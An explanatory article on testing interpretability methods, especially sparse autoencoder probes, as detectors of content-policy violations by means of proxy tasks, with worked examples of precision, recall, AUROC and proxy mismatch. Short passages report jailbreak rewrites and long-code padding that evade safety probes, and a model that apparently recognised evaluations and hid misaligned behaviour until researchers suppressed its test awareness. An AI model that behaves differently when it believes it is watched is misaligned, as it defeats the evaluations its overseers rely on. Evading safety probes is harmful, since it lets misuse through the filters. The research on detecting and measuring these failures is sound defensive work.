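# Using proxy tasks to validate interpretability methods for policy concept detection in language models

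## Sparse autoencoder features, content policies and proxy tasks

Companies that run chatbots and online platforms write content policies, which define what texts count as violations and list inclusions and exceptions. A policy might forbid specific threats against a person, or posting somebody's home address. To apply the rule, a detector has to recognise a property of the text, called the policy concept, such as "a threat that names a time or place".

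A detector can be a separate program that reads the text, or a small classifier attached to the language model that is already processing it. The model turns the words into long lists of numbers, and the classifier may be able to detect a threat from those numbers. This second approach is attractive partly because it requires less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defending deployed models against misuse, uses such classifiers because they reuse what the model has computed while writing its reply. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, also want to see which concepts a decision rests on. Their best-known tool for that is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE.

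The obvious way to test a policy concept detector is on its target task, classifying real content according to the real policy. Data for this task are hard to get, so researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are labelled classification problems that are easier to obtain.

### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. An activation also depends on the earlier tokens, so in "I will burn your shop down on Friday" the activation at "Friday" can carry information about the threat as well as the day.

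Single entries of the vector are often hard to interpret. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that individual neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. SAEs are based on the idea that the interpretable units are directions in activation space, and that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few such directions from a very large set. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of linear representation as a hypothesis that holds in some settings and fails in others.

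An SAE is a small network with two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

W, b, D and c are learned numbers. The function σ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is one feature (also called a latent), and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. An entry of zero means the feature is inactive on this token. There are usually far more features than entries in x. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features on one model, Google's Gemma-2-9B.

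Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The penalty adds up the features' sizes because a count of active features, which would seem more natural, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. As Barez and colleagues explain, a count therefore gives gradient descent no guidance. Halving every entry of z and doubling every column of D would lower the summed penalty without making anything sparser, so designers fix the length of each column at one. The penalty still causes shrinkage, which means it makes features weaker even where the concept is plainly present. Newer designs avoid this in different ways. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate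 threshold for each feature.

An SAE is trained without a list of concepts. Afterwards, a person or another language model examines the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a description of it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat each description as a hypothesis about what the feature does. Stronger tests of that hypothesis include near misses, which are texts that resemble the concept but are not instances of it.

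A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose that each word of the threat above is one token, and that three features of an SAE are active somewhere in the sentence (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Threat of harm | Fire | Day of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| burn | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| shop | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| down | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Friday | 0.6 | 0 | 3.1 |
| the other four words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At "Friday", the SAE reconstructs the activation as the sum of 0.6 times the threat direction, 3.1 times the day direction and the constant c. Thousands of other features contribute nothing to the sum.

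No feature here corresponds to the policy concept, "a threat that names a time or place". The day feature activates on "We close on Friday", which is harmless, and the threat feature activates on "I will burn your shop down", which names no time. Requiring both features to activate can also give wrong results, since a victim's report of a threat made last Friday would probably activate both. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives a simpler example of the same mismatch, in which the concept "is the letter L" may exist inside a model only as "is a capital L or is a lowercase l".

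### From features to a detector

An SAE produces one value per feature per token, but a policy decision concerns a whole text, so the token values have to be reduced to one value per feature. Last-token reading uses the values at the final token, on the reasoning that everything relevant has come before it. In the toy sentence, these are 0.6 for threat, 0 for fire and 3.1 for day. Pooling combines the values over all tokens. Max pooling keeps each feature's highest value, which gives 2.0, 2.4 and 3.1 for the same three features. Mean pooling takes each feature's average, which gives about 0.59, 0.44 and 0.39.

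The choice of pooling rule can decide whether a text is flagged. If the detector flags a text whenever the threat feature exceeds 1, max pooling catches the sentence and last-token reading misses it. But in a long, innocent document, a single stray activation is enough to raise the maximum. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal research note from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues report that max pooling produces roughly a hundred times as many active features per prompt, which gives a classifier much more to overfit. The evidence does not favour one rule everywhere. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper proposing a new kind of SAE, found mean pooling slightly better than max pooling in its probing tests, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* smooths scores over neighbouring tokens so that an isolated spike does not trigger a flag.

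Once each feature has a single value, the simplest detector applies a threshold to one feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such detectors, which they called 1-sparse probes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAE tools for the Qwen language models, uses a small group of features instead. It selects features that are active substantially more often on toxic examples than on clean ones and applies them directly as a rule. Users can trace the rule's decision to flag a text to a feature, a layer and a token.

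A k-sparse probe may use k features and learns a weight for each. Kantamneni and colleagues build theirs in two stages. For every feature they compute the average value on the positive training texts and the average on the negative ones, and they keep the k features for which the two averages lie furthest apart. Then they fit a logistic regression to those k values:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k + v

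Here p is the estimated probability that the text is positive, and the weights w and the constant v come from the training labels. k was set to 16 for probes meant to be easy for a person to read, and to 128 for probes meant to perform well.

The regression can also use all the features at once. With so many inputs and so few labelled texts, it would overfit badly, so researchers usually add a penalty on the size of the weights that drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues did this for questions about bioweapons. For harmful prompts, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an elastic net, which penalises both the absolute sizes of the weights and their squares.

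A decision tree replaces the weighted sum with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the threat feature is active and, if so, whether a feature for a time or place is also active. A tree can therefore require both, whereas in a weighted sum a very strong threat score may make up for a missing time or place. Bricken and colleagues drew such a tree for their bioweapons task with three features: dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable.

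All of these compete with a method that needs no SAE. A dense linear probe is a linear classifier, commonly a logistic regression, on the full activation vector:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + v)))

A probe trained on the model's activations takes little compute, is hard to beat, and can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. But its weights apply to thousands of unlabeled numbers, so nobody can tell what it has learned by looking at the weights. It may have learned a spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of the concept. For example, if every threat in the training set is short and every harmless text is long, a probe can do well by measuring length.

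Smith and colleagues expected probes restricted to a few meaningful SAE features to work better on new kinds of text than dense probes, because they would be less likely to pick up minor spurious correlations. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the features are meaningful and that a few of them can capture the concept.

A fair comparison also requires both probes to use the same tokens. If the SAE probe pools over all tokens while the dense probe uses only the last, the result reflects the difference in pooling as well as the difference in features. Lamsiyah and colleagues find that some favourable results for SAE classifiers came from comparisons with last-token baselines, and that in experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, the apparent advantage of pooled SAE probes shrank once the dense baselines could pool too.

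Success with any probe shows that the activations contain the information. Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses that information. This limit is tolerable for a policy filter, which only has to classify the text correctly.

### Measuring a detector

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* uses 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, and sets the probe's threshold so that it flags at most 5% of the benign texts held out for calibration. On a test set of that size, a hypothetical detector might catch 720 of the 900 violations and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 harmless texts.

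Recall is the share of violations that the detector catches, 720 out of 900, or 0.80. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 720 out of 765, or 0.94. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.86 here. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low.

Suppose the same detector is run on a million real messages, of which one in a thousand is a violation. It still catches 80% of the violations, or 800 of 1,000, and still flags 5% of the harmless messages, which now amounts to 49,950. Precision falls to under 0.02 and F1 to about 0.03, and a moderator who opens the flagged messages will find about one violation in every 63. The detector distinguishes violations from harmless messages as well as before, but its scores fall because harmless messages make up a much larger share of the data.

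Most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). It is the probability that the detector scores a random violation higher than a random harmless text. Suppose two violations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. It also doesn't change when violations become rarer, so it would stay the same despite the fall from 0.94 to under 0.02 in the example. A team therefore can't use AUROC alone to estimate how many false alarms its moderators will face.

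Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. One form is a change in how common violations are. Other forms affect the texts themselves, such as a new language, new slang or users disguising their requests. Researchers imitate these changes to the texts with an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, which they choose to differ from the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the language of the test prompts for some of their probes and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters for others. Test data from the same source as the training data will not expose a spurious correlation, because the misleading cue works there too.

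### Why researchers need proxies

The most direct test of a policy detector would use a large, well-labelled sample of real violations, but for many policies researchers have no such sample they could use, let alone publish. Messages that leak personal data contain that data, so putting them in a public benchmark would repeat the leak. A thorough collection of requests and answers about making a pathogen more dangerous would itself be hazardous; Bricken and colleagues trained their bioweapons classifiers on synthetic prompts. Rare violations are also expensive to label. If one message in a thousand is a violation, annotators must read a thousand messages on average to find one. Preselecting messages reduces that work, but the sample then takes on the biases of the selection method.

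Careful reviewers can also disagree over whether a message such as "you'll be sorry by Friday" is a specific threat, and no detector can match both of their labels. Kantamneni and colleagues count scarce examples and partly wrong labels among the realistic conditions under which a probe should work. They simulate these conditions by withholding training examples and flipping labels in public datasets.

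A proxy task avoids these obstacles, but it leaves a gap between what the researcher measures and what matters. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), an essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for organising research around such tasks. Nanda and colleagues consider a proxy task good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about progress on the real goal. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise for it. For example, they describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, which would get top marks on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

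In this literature, "proxy" can also refer to a metric that stands in for the quality of an SAE, apart from any policy. Researchers want to know whether an SAE's features match the concepts that the language model actually uses, but they cannot check this directly because nobody has a list of a model's true features. As Chanin describes, the field relies on proxy metrics instead. The oldest is reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues, who spent much of 2024 on SAEs, regret using the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity to guide their work. An error of zero would be excellent, but they could not say what a somewhat lower error implied about how useful the SAE was.

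So a proxy task stands in for the target task, and a proxy metric stands in for the quality of the SAE. One dataset can serve in both roles, which is where the confusion starts. Take the task of guessing a person's profession from a short biography. In SAEBench, a standard suite of SAE tests, a k-sparse probe on a task like this yields a score for the SAE, and the comparison of interest is between one SAE and another. Someone building a filter for personal information might use the same biographies to choose between an SAE probe and a dense probe. An SAE could beat every other SAE on the biographies and still lose to the dense probe, in which case it is a fine SAE by that metric and the wrong choice for the filter. (Barez and colleagues use "proxy" in yet another way, for the SAE itself as a simplified model of the network it was trained on.)

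For choosing a detector, the order in which a proxy task ranks the methods matters more than their exact scores, because the goal is to find the method that would also do best on the target task. Suppose a dense probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on the proxy and a k-sparse probe reaches 0.93. Both scores will probably change on real messages, but the proxy has still identified the better method if the dense probe stays ahead. A proxy can therefore be harder than the target and still be useful. But a proxy on which every method scores 0.99 is nearly useless for choosing between them, however closely its texts resemble real messages.

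## How a proxy task is chosen to stand in for a written policy

To judge whether a dataset can stand in for a policy, a researcher first has to know what the policy contains. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small language model to read any policy together with a text and decide whether the text violates it. The policies they wrote for this purpose all have four parts: a definition of the harm, a list of what counts as a violation (the inclusion criteria), a list of exceptions (the exclusion criteria), and examples of borderline cases. A threat policy in this format might look like this (the wording is invented):

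| Part | Threat policy |
|---|---|
| Definition | A specific threat announces physical harm to a person or their property and names a time or place |
| Inclusions | Threats in polite language; threats with a condition attached, such as "if you open on Friday, I'll burn the shop down" |
| Exclusions | Reports of a threat that somebody else made; lines from fiction or song lyrics |
| Borderline case | "You'll be sorry by Friday" is no violation, because it announces no physical harm |

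The exclusions matter as much as the definition. A victim who writes "he said he'd burn my shop down on Friday" uses nearly the same words as the person who made the threat, and only the exclusion keeps that message from counting as a violation.

Chakrabarti and colleagues accept a policy as clear only if people who apply it independently reach nearly the same labels, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between them. A rule like "prohibit offensive content about protected groups" fails because readers must rely on their own sense of what is offensive. A better rule defines the forbidden act and lists the groups. To find the unclear passages in a draft, the team had a language model paraphrase it. An AI labelling tool then applied both versions to the same texts, and people read the texts on which the labels differed. The team revised the draft and repeated the process until the labels from the two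 versions agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They also avoided criteria that depend on something outside the text, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Many real policies contain such criteria, so this format covers only part of what moderators decide.

The team then made stricter and more permissive versions of each policy by adding, removing or narrowing inclusions and exceptions, so the same text could be a violation under one version and acceptable under another. Public datasets usually have one fixed label per text, which makes them awkward to use as proxies. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, most public benchmarks either don't disclose the instructions their labellers followed or disclose instructions that amount to little more than "label hate speech". They found no outside dataset with published guidelines for violent threats, harassment, self-harm, sexual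 content or drug sales. Without guidelines, a researcher has to guess the rule behind a dataset's labels.

Real policies are also much longer than the one in the table. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. They divide a policy into descriptions of the labels (what to flag), the principles behind them (why), and detailed rules with exceptions (how). They then asked language models to moderate posts using different amounts of Bluesky's policy. With the label descriptions alone, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The detail mostly stops a moderator from flagging too much, so a proxy whose labellers worked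 from a one-line description probably has too many positives.

Even with the full policy, the best model reached an F1 of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts, though Bluesky's own moderation system scored only 0.22. The detailed rules in this experiment were partly a stand-in, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow. Majumdar and colleagues instead used the rules of Hive, the outside service that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

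### A proxy that agrees with the policy and still misleads

The most basic requirement is that the proxy's positives should be the policy's violations, or close to them. Suppose a team wants to enforce the threat policy and has a public dataset of toxic messages, meaning rude or abusive ones. To see how well toxicity can stand in for threats, take 10,000 messages that carry both labels (all the numbers here are invented):

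| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific threat | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No specific threat | 920 | 8,980 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The two labels agree on 80 + 8,980 = 9,060 messages, or 90.6%. This figure overstates how closely they match, because nearly all of the agreement comes from messages that are neither toxic nor threatening. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the policy on 99%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they are identical. The two labels here would agree by chance on 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 89.2% of the messages, so kappa is (0.906 − 0.892) / (1 − 0.892), or about 0.13.

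A detector that recognises toxicity perfectly might flag 1,000 messages, of which 80 are threats. On the policy, it would have 8% precision and 80% recall, because it would miss the 20 threats written in polite language, such as "On Friday at noon I shall set fire to your shop". Further work on the proxy could not improve these results, since the detector's score there is already perfect.

A second detector flags 150 messages, of which 140 are toxic and 70 are specific threats. The two compare as follows:

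| | Perfect toxicity detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision on the proxy | 100% | 93% |
| Recall on the proxy | 100% | 14% |
| Precision on the policy | 8% | 47% |
| Recall on the policy | 80% | 70% |

The second detector does poorly on the proxy task, where it beats the toxicity detector on neither precision nor recall. But when moderators apply the actual policy, they read 150 messages to find 70 threats with the second detector, and 1,000 messages to find 80 with the toxicity detector. Anyone who needs precision and trusts the proxy will therefore wrongly choose the toxicity detector.

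AUROC would not have exposed the mistake either. If a tie counts as half a win, the AUROCs are 1.00 and 0.57 on the proxy. On the policy, both are 0.85, because a few hundred extra false alarms among 9,900 harmless messages barely change AUROC. The team would need both the right labels and a metric that reflects the moderators' workload.

### Other ways in which a proxy can differ

Even if a proxy task has suitable positive examples, its negative examples can be too easy. If the harmless texts are all about cooking and football, the task doesn't test whether a detector can tell a threat from a report of one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarm rates for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens wrongly flagged 1.05% of ordinary prompts but 11.41% of near misses, such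 as a request to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax data breach. Near misses can also change which method has the lower false alarm rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job, raised fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary prompts (0.3%) but slightly more on near misses (14.09%).

The type of text should match too, because people phrase things differently in a chat, a news article and a social media post. Meta built the safety classifier Llama Guard to check chatbot conversations against its own list of harms. When Majumdar and colleagues ran it on Bluesky posts, it flagged 15% of posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and public bodies, none of which human annotators considered a violation. On random posts its F1 was 0.14. Replacing Meta's list of harms with Bluesky's policy raised this to 0.24, still well below the 0.44 of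 the general-purpose model that Llama Guard was built from. The wrong policy explains part of the failure, but the rest must come from Llama Guard's specialised training, which used different texts as well as different rules.

Users can also change their text to evade the detector. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe missed about 14% of short, plainly worded attacks. It missed 70% when the team rewrote such attacks with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden requests past a model's safeguards. A proxy task made of honest requests would not reveal this weakness.

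A proxy and its target can differ in the context surrounding the text. Majumdar and colleagues judged each post by itself, and they point out that whether a reply is rude may depend on the conversation before it. A proxy made of single messages can't test whether a detector uses that context.

The share of violations affects precision directly, as the earlier calculation with a million messages showed, but it often changes together with how difficult the violations are. In the Bluesky study, human annotators found violations in 2.7% of random posts and in 83.7% of posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Here is how Gemini 3.5, the best of the models on random posts, did on each set:

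| | Posts Bluesky had labelled | Random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Recall | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

Recall depends only on the violations, so it would have stayed about the same if only their share had changed. Instead it fell by 30 points, so the violations that Bluesky had already caught were probably easier to recognise. The random sample contains only about 27 violations, which makes its recall imprecise, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain a 30-point drop.

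The labelled posts would also be a poor proxy for choosing a model, because all four models in the main comparison scored 0.92 on them, while their scores on random posts ranged from 0.41 to 0.60. This mistake is common because violations that somebody has already caught are the easiest to collect.

Where the evidence lies in the text matters because a probe pools its scores across tokens. A threat may fill a whole message or take up one line near the end of a long document. When Kramár and colleagues placed attacks among long stretches of program code, the linear probe missed 99.13% of them, compared with 13.69% of short attacks. It failed because it averaged the scores of all the tokens. In an invented example, if 50 attack tokens score +10 each and 900,000 code tokens score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1.

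The team also tried a probe that smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the maximum. It missed only 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe. On short attacks the two probes performed similarly, missing 11.37% and 13.69%. A proxy made of short texts would therefore not have revealed the most important difference between them, and a researcher who compares pooling rules for SAE features on short texts alone could miss a similar difference.

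Who applied the labels also matters when choosing a proxy task. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the labelling process at Meta. Policy writers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend about two months training expert reviewers. The reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, many of which go through several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. People who label public datasets have rarely had such training, and a detector can score well on their labels by learning their habits.

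Disagreement between labellers is most damaging when two detectors perform similarly. In the Bluesky study, two authors labelled all the posts with a high kappa of 0.81. But when two annotators judged which of two models had decided better on posts where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. Where one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the annotators agreed on the better decision in just 40% of cases. They could also answer "both" or "neither", which leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no label. Still, two good detectors differ mainly on hard texts, where labels are least reliable. A lead of one or two points on a proxy may therefore reflect the annotators' judgments more than a difference in detector quality.

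The score on the proxy should weight each type of error by how serious it is to the people using the detector. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on near misses. Almost all real prompts are harmless, so even a small false alarm rate on ordinary prompts would affect many users. They considered it acceptable to occasionally flag a near miss, such as a legitimate security question. Other policies need different weights. For example, a platform that deletes messages automatically might give false alarms on near misses a high weight, because it could delete a victim's report of a threat.

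In the toxicity example, the perfect toxicity detector misses 20 threats and raises 920 false alarms, while the second detector misses 30 and raises 80. The toxicity detector catches 10 more threats but raises 840 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing one threat is worse than raising 84 false alarms. A security team protecting a public figure might think so, but a small forum with two volunteer moderators would not. Equal weights on the proxy would determine the choice of detector without anyone having considered this tradeoff.

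No available dataset is likely to match a policy in all these respects, which is one reason to use several proxies. The most worrying differences are those that affect some methods more than others, such as length, which hurts averaging far more than taking the maximum.

### The case for testing on proxies anyway

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues against responding to these problems by judging an SAE on its own properties, such as how well it reconstructs activations, partly because Nanda and colleagues had found reconstruction error disappointing. They learned much more from trying to use SAEs on tasks. The hope that sparse SAE probes would hold up better on new kinds of text was largely mistaken. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. But SAEs were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a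 goal that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The team decided to give SAEs a lower priority, and doubts that it could have decided this with any confidence without such tasks.

In their scheme, every proxy task belongs to a "North Star", the real goal that the task is supposed to track. They say "proxy" rather than the more usual "downstream task" partly as a reminder that the task isn't the goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the essay, Nanda gives two reasons for this approach: an objective task helps show that a finding is true, and a task tied to a real goal helps show that it is useful.

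Sam Marks's *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* makes a similar case. One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision. The maps looked convincing, but researchers later got equally convincing maps from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. An illusion like this should be exposed as soon as someone tries to use the method for something practical. Marks therefore asks researchers to solve a task whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and to beat the best simpler method that has access to the same data.

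Marks's own work shows how hard that last condition is to meet. He and his co-authors built a classifier to guess people's professions from short biographies. Profession and gender went together in the training data, so the classifier was liable to learn gender by mistake. They found the internal features related to gender and switched them off. Marks later learned that a much simpler method, deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier, was competitive. He worries that the interpretability method may be no more than "fancy token deletion" until somebody finds a task on which it succeeds and deleting words fails. A proxy for a threat policy needs a similar comparison between the SAE features and a plain list of violent words. If the list does as well, the result isn't evidence that the features represent anything more than those words.

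Policy detection may not be the task that suits SAEs best. In the talk, Nanda says that SAEs work well when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but do worse than simple methods such as linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. A written policy specifies the concept in advance. In a later post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks similarly argues that standard machine learning is the better tool for problems that are easy to detect from behaviour. People can usually label a policy violation by reading the text, so an SAE probe has to offer something extra, such as better results with few labels or on new kinds of text, both of which proxy tasks can test.

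Some researchers reject the emphasis on tasks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, partly because such understanding makes it easier to find out what is going on. That is a reason to continue basic research on SAEs, but it does little to help a team choosing a filter, because the team needs to know which one classifies messages correctly.

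### Goodhart's law

The main objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, and the toxicity example shows how it can affect a policy detector. Suppose the team improves the second detector until it recognises toxicity perfectly. Its recall on the proxy rises from 14% to 100%, but on the policy its recall rises by only 10 points and its precision falls from 47% to 8%. Most toxic messages are insults without threats, so the detector improves on the proxy mostly by learning to flag insults.

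Liu and colleagues observed something similar when they trained language models to explain step by step whether a piece of content violates a policy and then give a verdict. At first they rewarded only correct verdicts, and the explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, until little remained but the verdict. The measured rate of factual errors in the explanations also fell, because shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong, not because the models had become better at basing their reasoning on the content. The team then also rewarded the length and quality of the reasoning, which helped but replaced one proxy with several.

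Nanda and colleagues mainly reply that researchers should regularly look for flaws in their own proxies, asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal, what it fails to measure, and what happens on different data. When a proxy stops tracking the goal, they should change or replace it. If even the best available proxies are very limited, they should usually wait for better ones. This advice is sensible, but it relies on researchers noticing when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal, and the essay offers no test for that. The essay's goals mostly concern future AI models, so researchers often have nothing to check a proxy against.

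The essay describes a more concrete safeguard from Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic. Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of focusing on them during the research. His team worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When the team subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. The team could properly adjust its method to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, but the 8% would have meant very little if they had also adjusted it to produce as much misbehaviour as possible.

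A team with a content policy can follow the same rule more easily, since its target task already exists. It can develop its detectors on proxies and keep a small set of real, expertly labelled messages for a single comparison at the end. The few hundred examples that Meta's process starts with would be too few to train some detectors, but they can reveal a large error in the ranking. If 200 of them are violations and a detector catches 160, its recall is 80%, give or take about six points. The toxicity example would take even less work. A reviewer who checked 100 randomly chosen flags from each detector would expect to find about 8 real threats among the toxicity detector's flags and about 47 among the other's.

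## Anthropic's test on bioweapons questions

In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues published their note on detecting harmful questions about bioweapons. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* website lists it as preliminary, and they ask readers to treat it like early results that a colleague presents at a lab meeting. They trained their detectors on artificially generated (synthetic) prompts, then tested them on five synthetic datasets and one named "human", presumably written by people. SAE features with max pooling did best on the synthetic datasets but not on the human one.

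The detectors had to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones on related subjects. They couldn't rely on topic alone, since a medical student and someone planning an attack can ask about the same pathogen.

### The models and the extra biology text

Bricken and colleagues used a small 18-layer model from the team's other experiments and a much larger commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They read activations from the middle layer of each. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had already trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Sonnet's middle layer.

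Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that even the largest of those SAEs had few features specific to bioweapons. The most relevant ones responded to text about making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. An SAE learns features that reduce its reconstruction error across all its training text, so it learns few features for a rare subject. The team therefore added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data. Afterwards, the feature that best predicted harmful prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens.

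The same problem could arise with other policies. A team that wants to detect specific threats may find that a ready-made SAE has a feature for violence but none for threats. The team would then have to train a new SAE on suitable text, a step that a dense probe doesn't require.

The main detectors were logistic regressions. For SAE features, Bricken and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the weights, which left a short list of features to inspect. For full activations, they penalised the squares of the weights, which shrinks the weights but leaves nearly all of them in use. They chose each penalty's strength using held-out prompts from the first synthetic dataset, or from the second for Sonnet. Synthetic text had therefore shaped the SAE's features, the classifier's weights and the penalty's strength before testing began.

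Prompt format also affected the scores. Developers often train chat models on conversations with markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. The team found that the language model's training text, the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts should all have these markers or all lack them. Adding missing markers to the classifier's prompts raised the scores of the feature-based detectors. A researcher who overlooked this could blame SAEs for low scores caused by inconsistent formatting.

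### Different results on synthetic and human prompts

The team tried last-token reading and max pooling on both features and full activations. Three choices had different effects on the two kinds of data:

| Choice | Synthetic datasets | Human dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling instead of last-token reading | Better | Worse |
| Max-pooled SAE features instead of a dense probe | Equal or better | Slightly worse on Sonnet |
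| Extra biology text in the SAE's training data | Better | No improvement |

A team that had only the synthetic datasets would have chosen max-pooled features from an SAE trained on extra biology text. Results on several test sets would have supported each part of that choice, but no part of it helped on the human prompts.

Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why last-token reading did better there. Max pooling leaves far more features active, and they suspect this let the classifier fit quirks of the synthetic prompts. Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests gave a contrary result on pooling, so the best pooling rule may differ even between similar tasks.

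The strongest results for SAE features come from the third synthetic dataset, which contains the second dataset's prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into encodings such as base64. The feature-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the dense probe 0.90. This means that, given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the feature-based detector ranked the harmless one higher about 4% of the time and the dense probe about 10%. The gap was smaller on the untranslated prompts.

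The team also gives the example of a harmless question about the long-term effects of pneumonia. The dense probe classified it differently depending on whether it was written in standard spelling or text-message shorthand. The feature-based detector correctly labelled both versions harmless.

This is some evidence that SAE features are more robust to changes in wording, which would be valuable in a filter that people try to evade. But the translated prompts keep the content and labels of the originals, so an irrelevant cue that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English may also do so in Korean. A detector that responds more to meaning than to spelling could still rely on that cue.

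### Decision trees and the SAE's reconstruction error

It is hard to read a rule from a weighted sum of many features, so Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees. A depth of five (at most five questions in a row) worked best on the validation prompts. The trees scored lower than the logistic regressions, but trees built on features scored higher than trees built on entries of the activation vector. Each question in a tree concerns a single number, so the advantage of features makes sense if one feature usually corresponds to a concept more closely than one entry does.

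All the thresholds in Anthropic's simple three-feature tree were close to zero, so each step in the tree effectively checks whether a feature is active at all. A moderator could compare such a rule with the written policy, which might justify accepting a lower score where people have to explain individual decisions.

The team got a more puzzling result from the residual x − x̂, the part of the activation x that is missing from the SAE's reconstruction x̂. They trained a logistic regression on the residual and gave its predicted probability to the feature-based classifier as an additional input. In a last-token test on Sonnet, this closed the gap between the feature-based classifier and the dense probe, but the logistic regression on the residual alone also performed about as well as the dense probe.

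The team didn't investigate further, but suggested that shrinkage might be responsible. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2.0 but the SAE's feature has a value of only 1.6. The missing 0.4 remains in the residual and points in the same direction. A linear classifier can make up for this weaker signal by giving it five times the weight.

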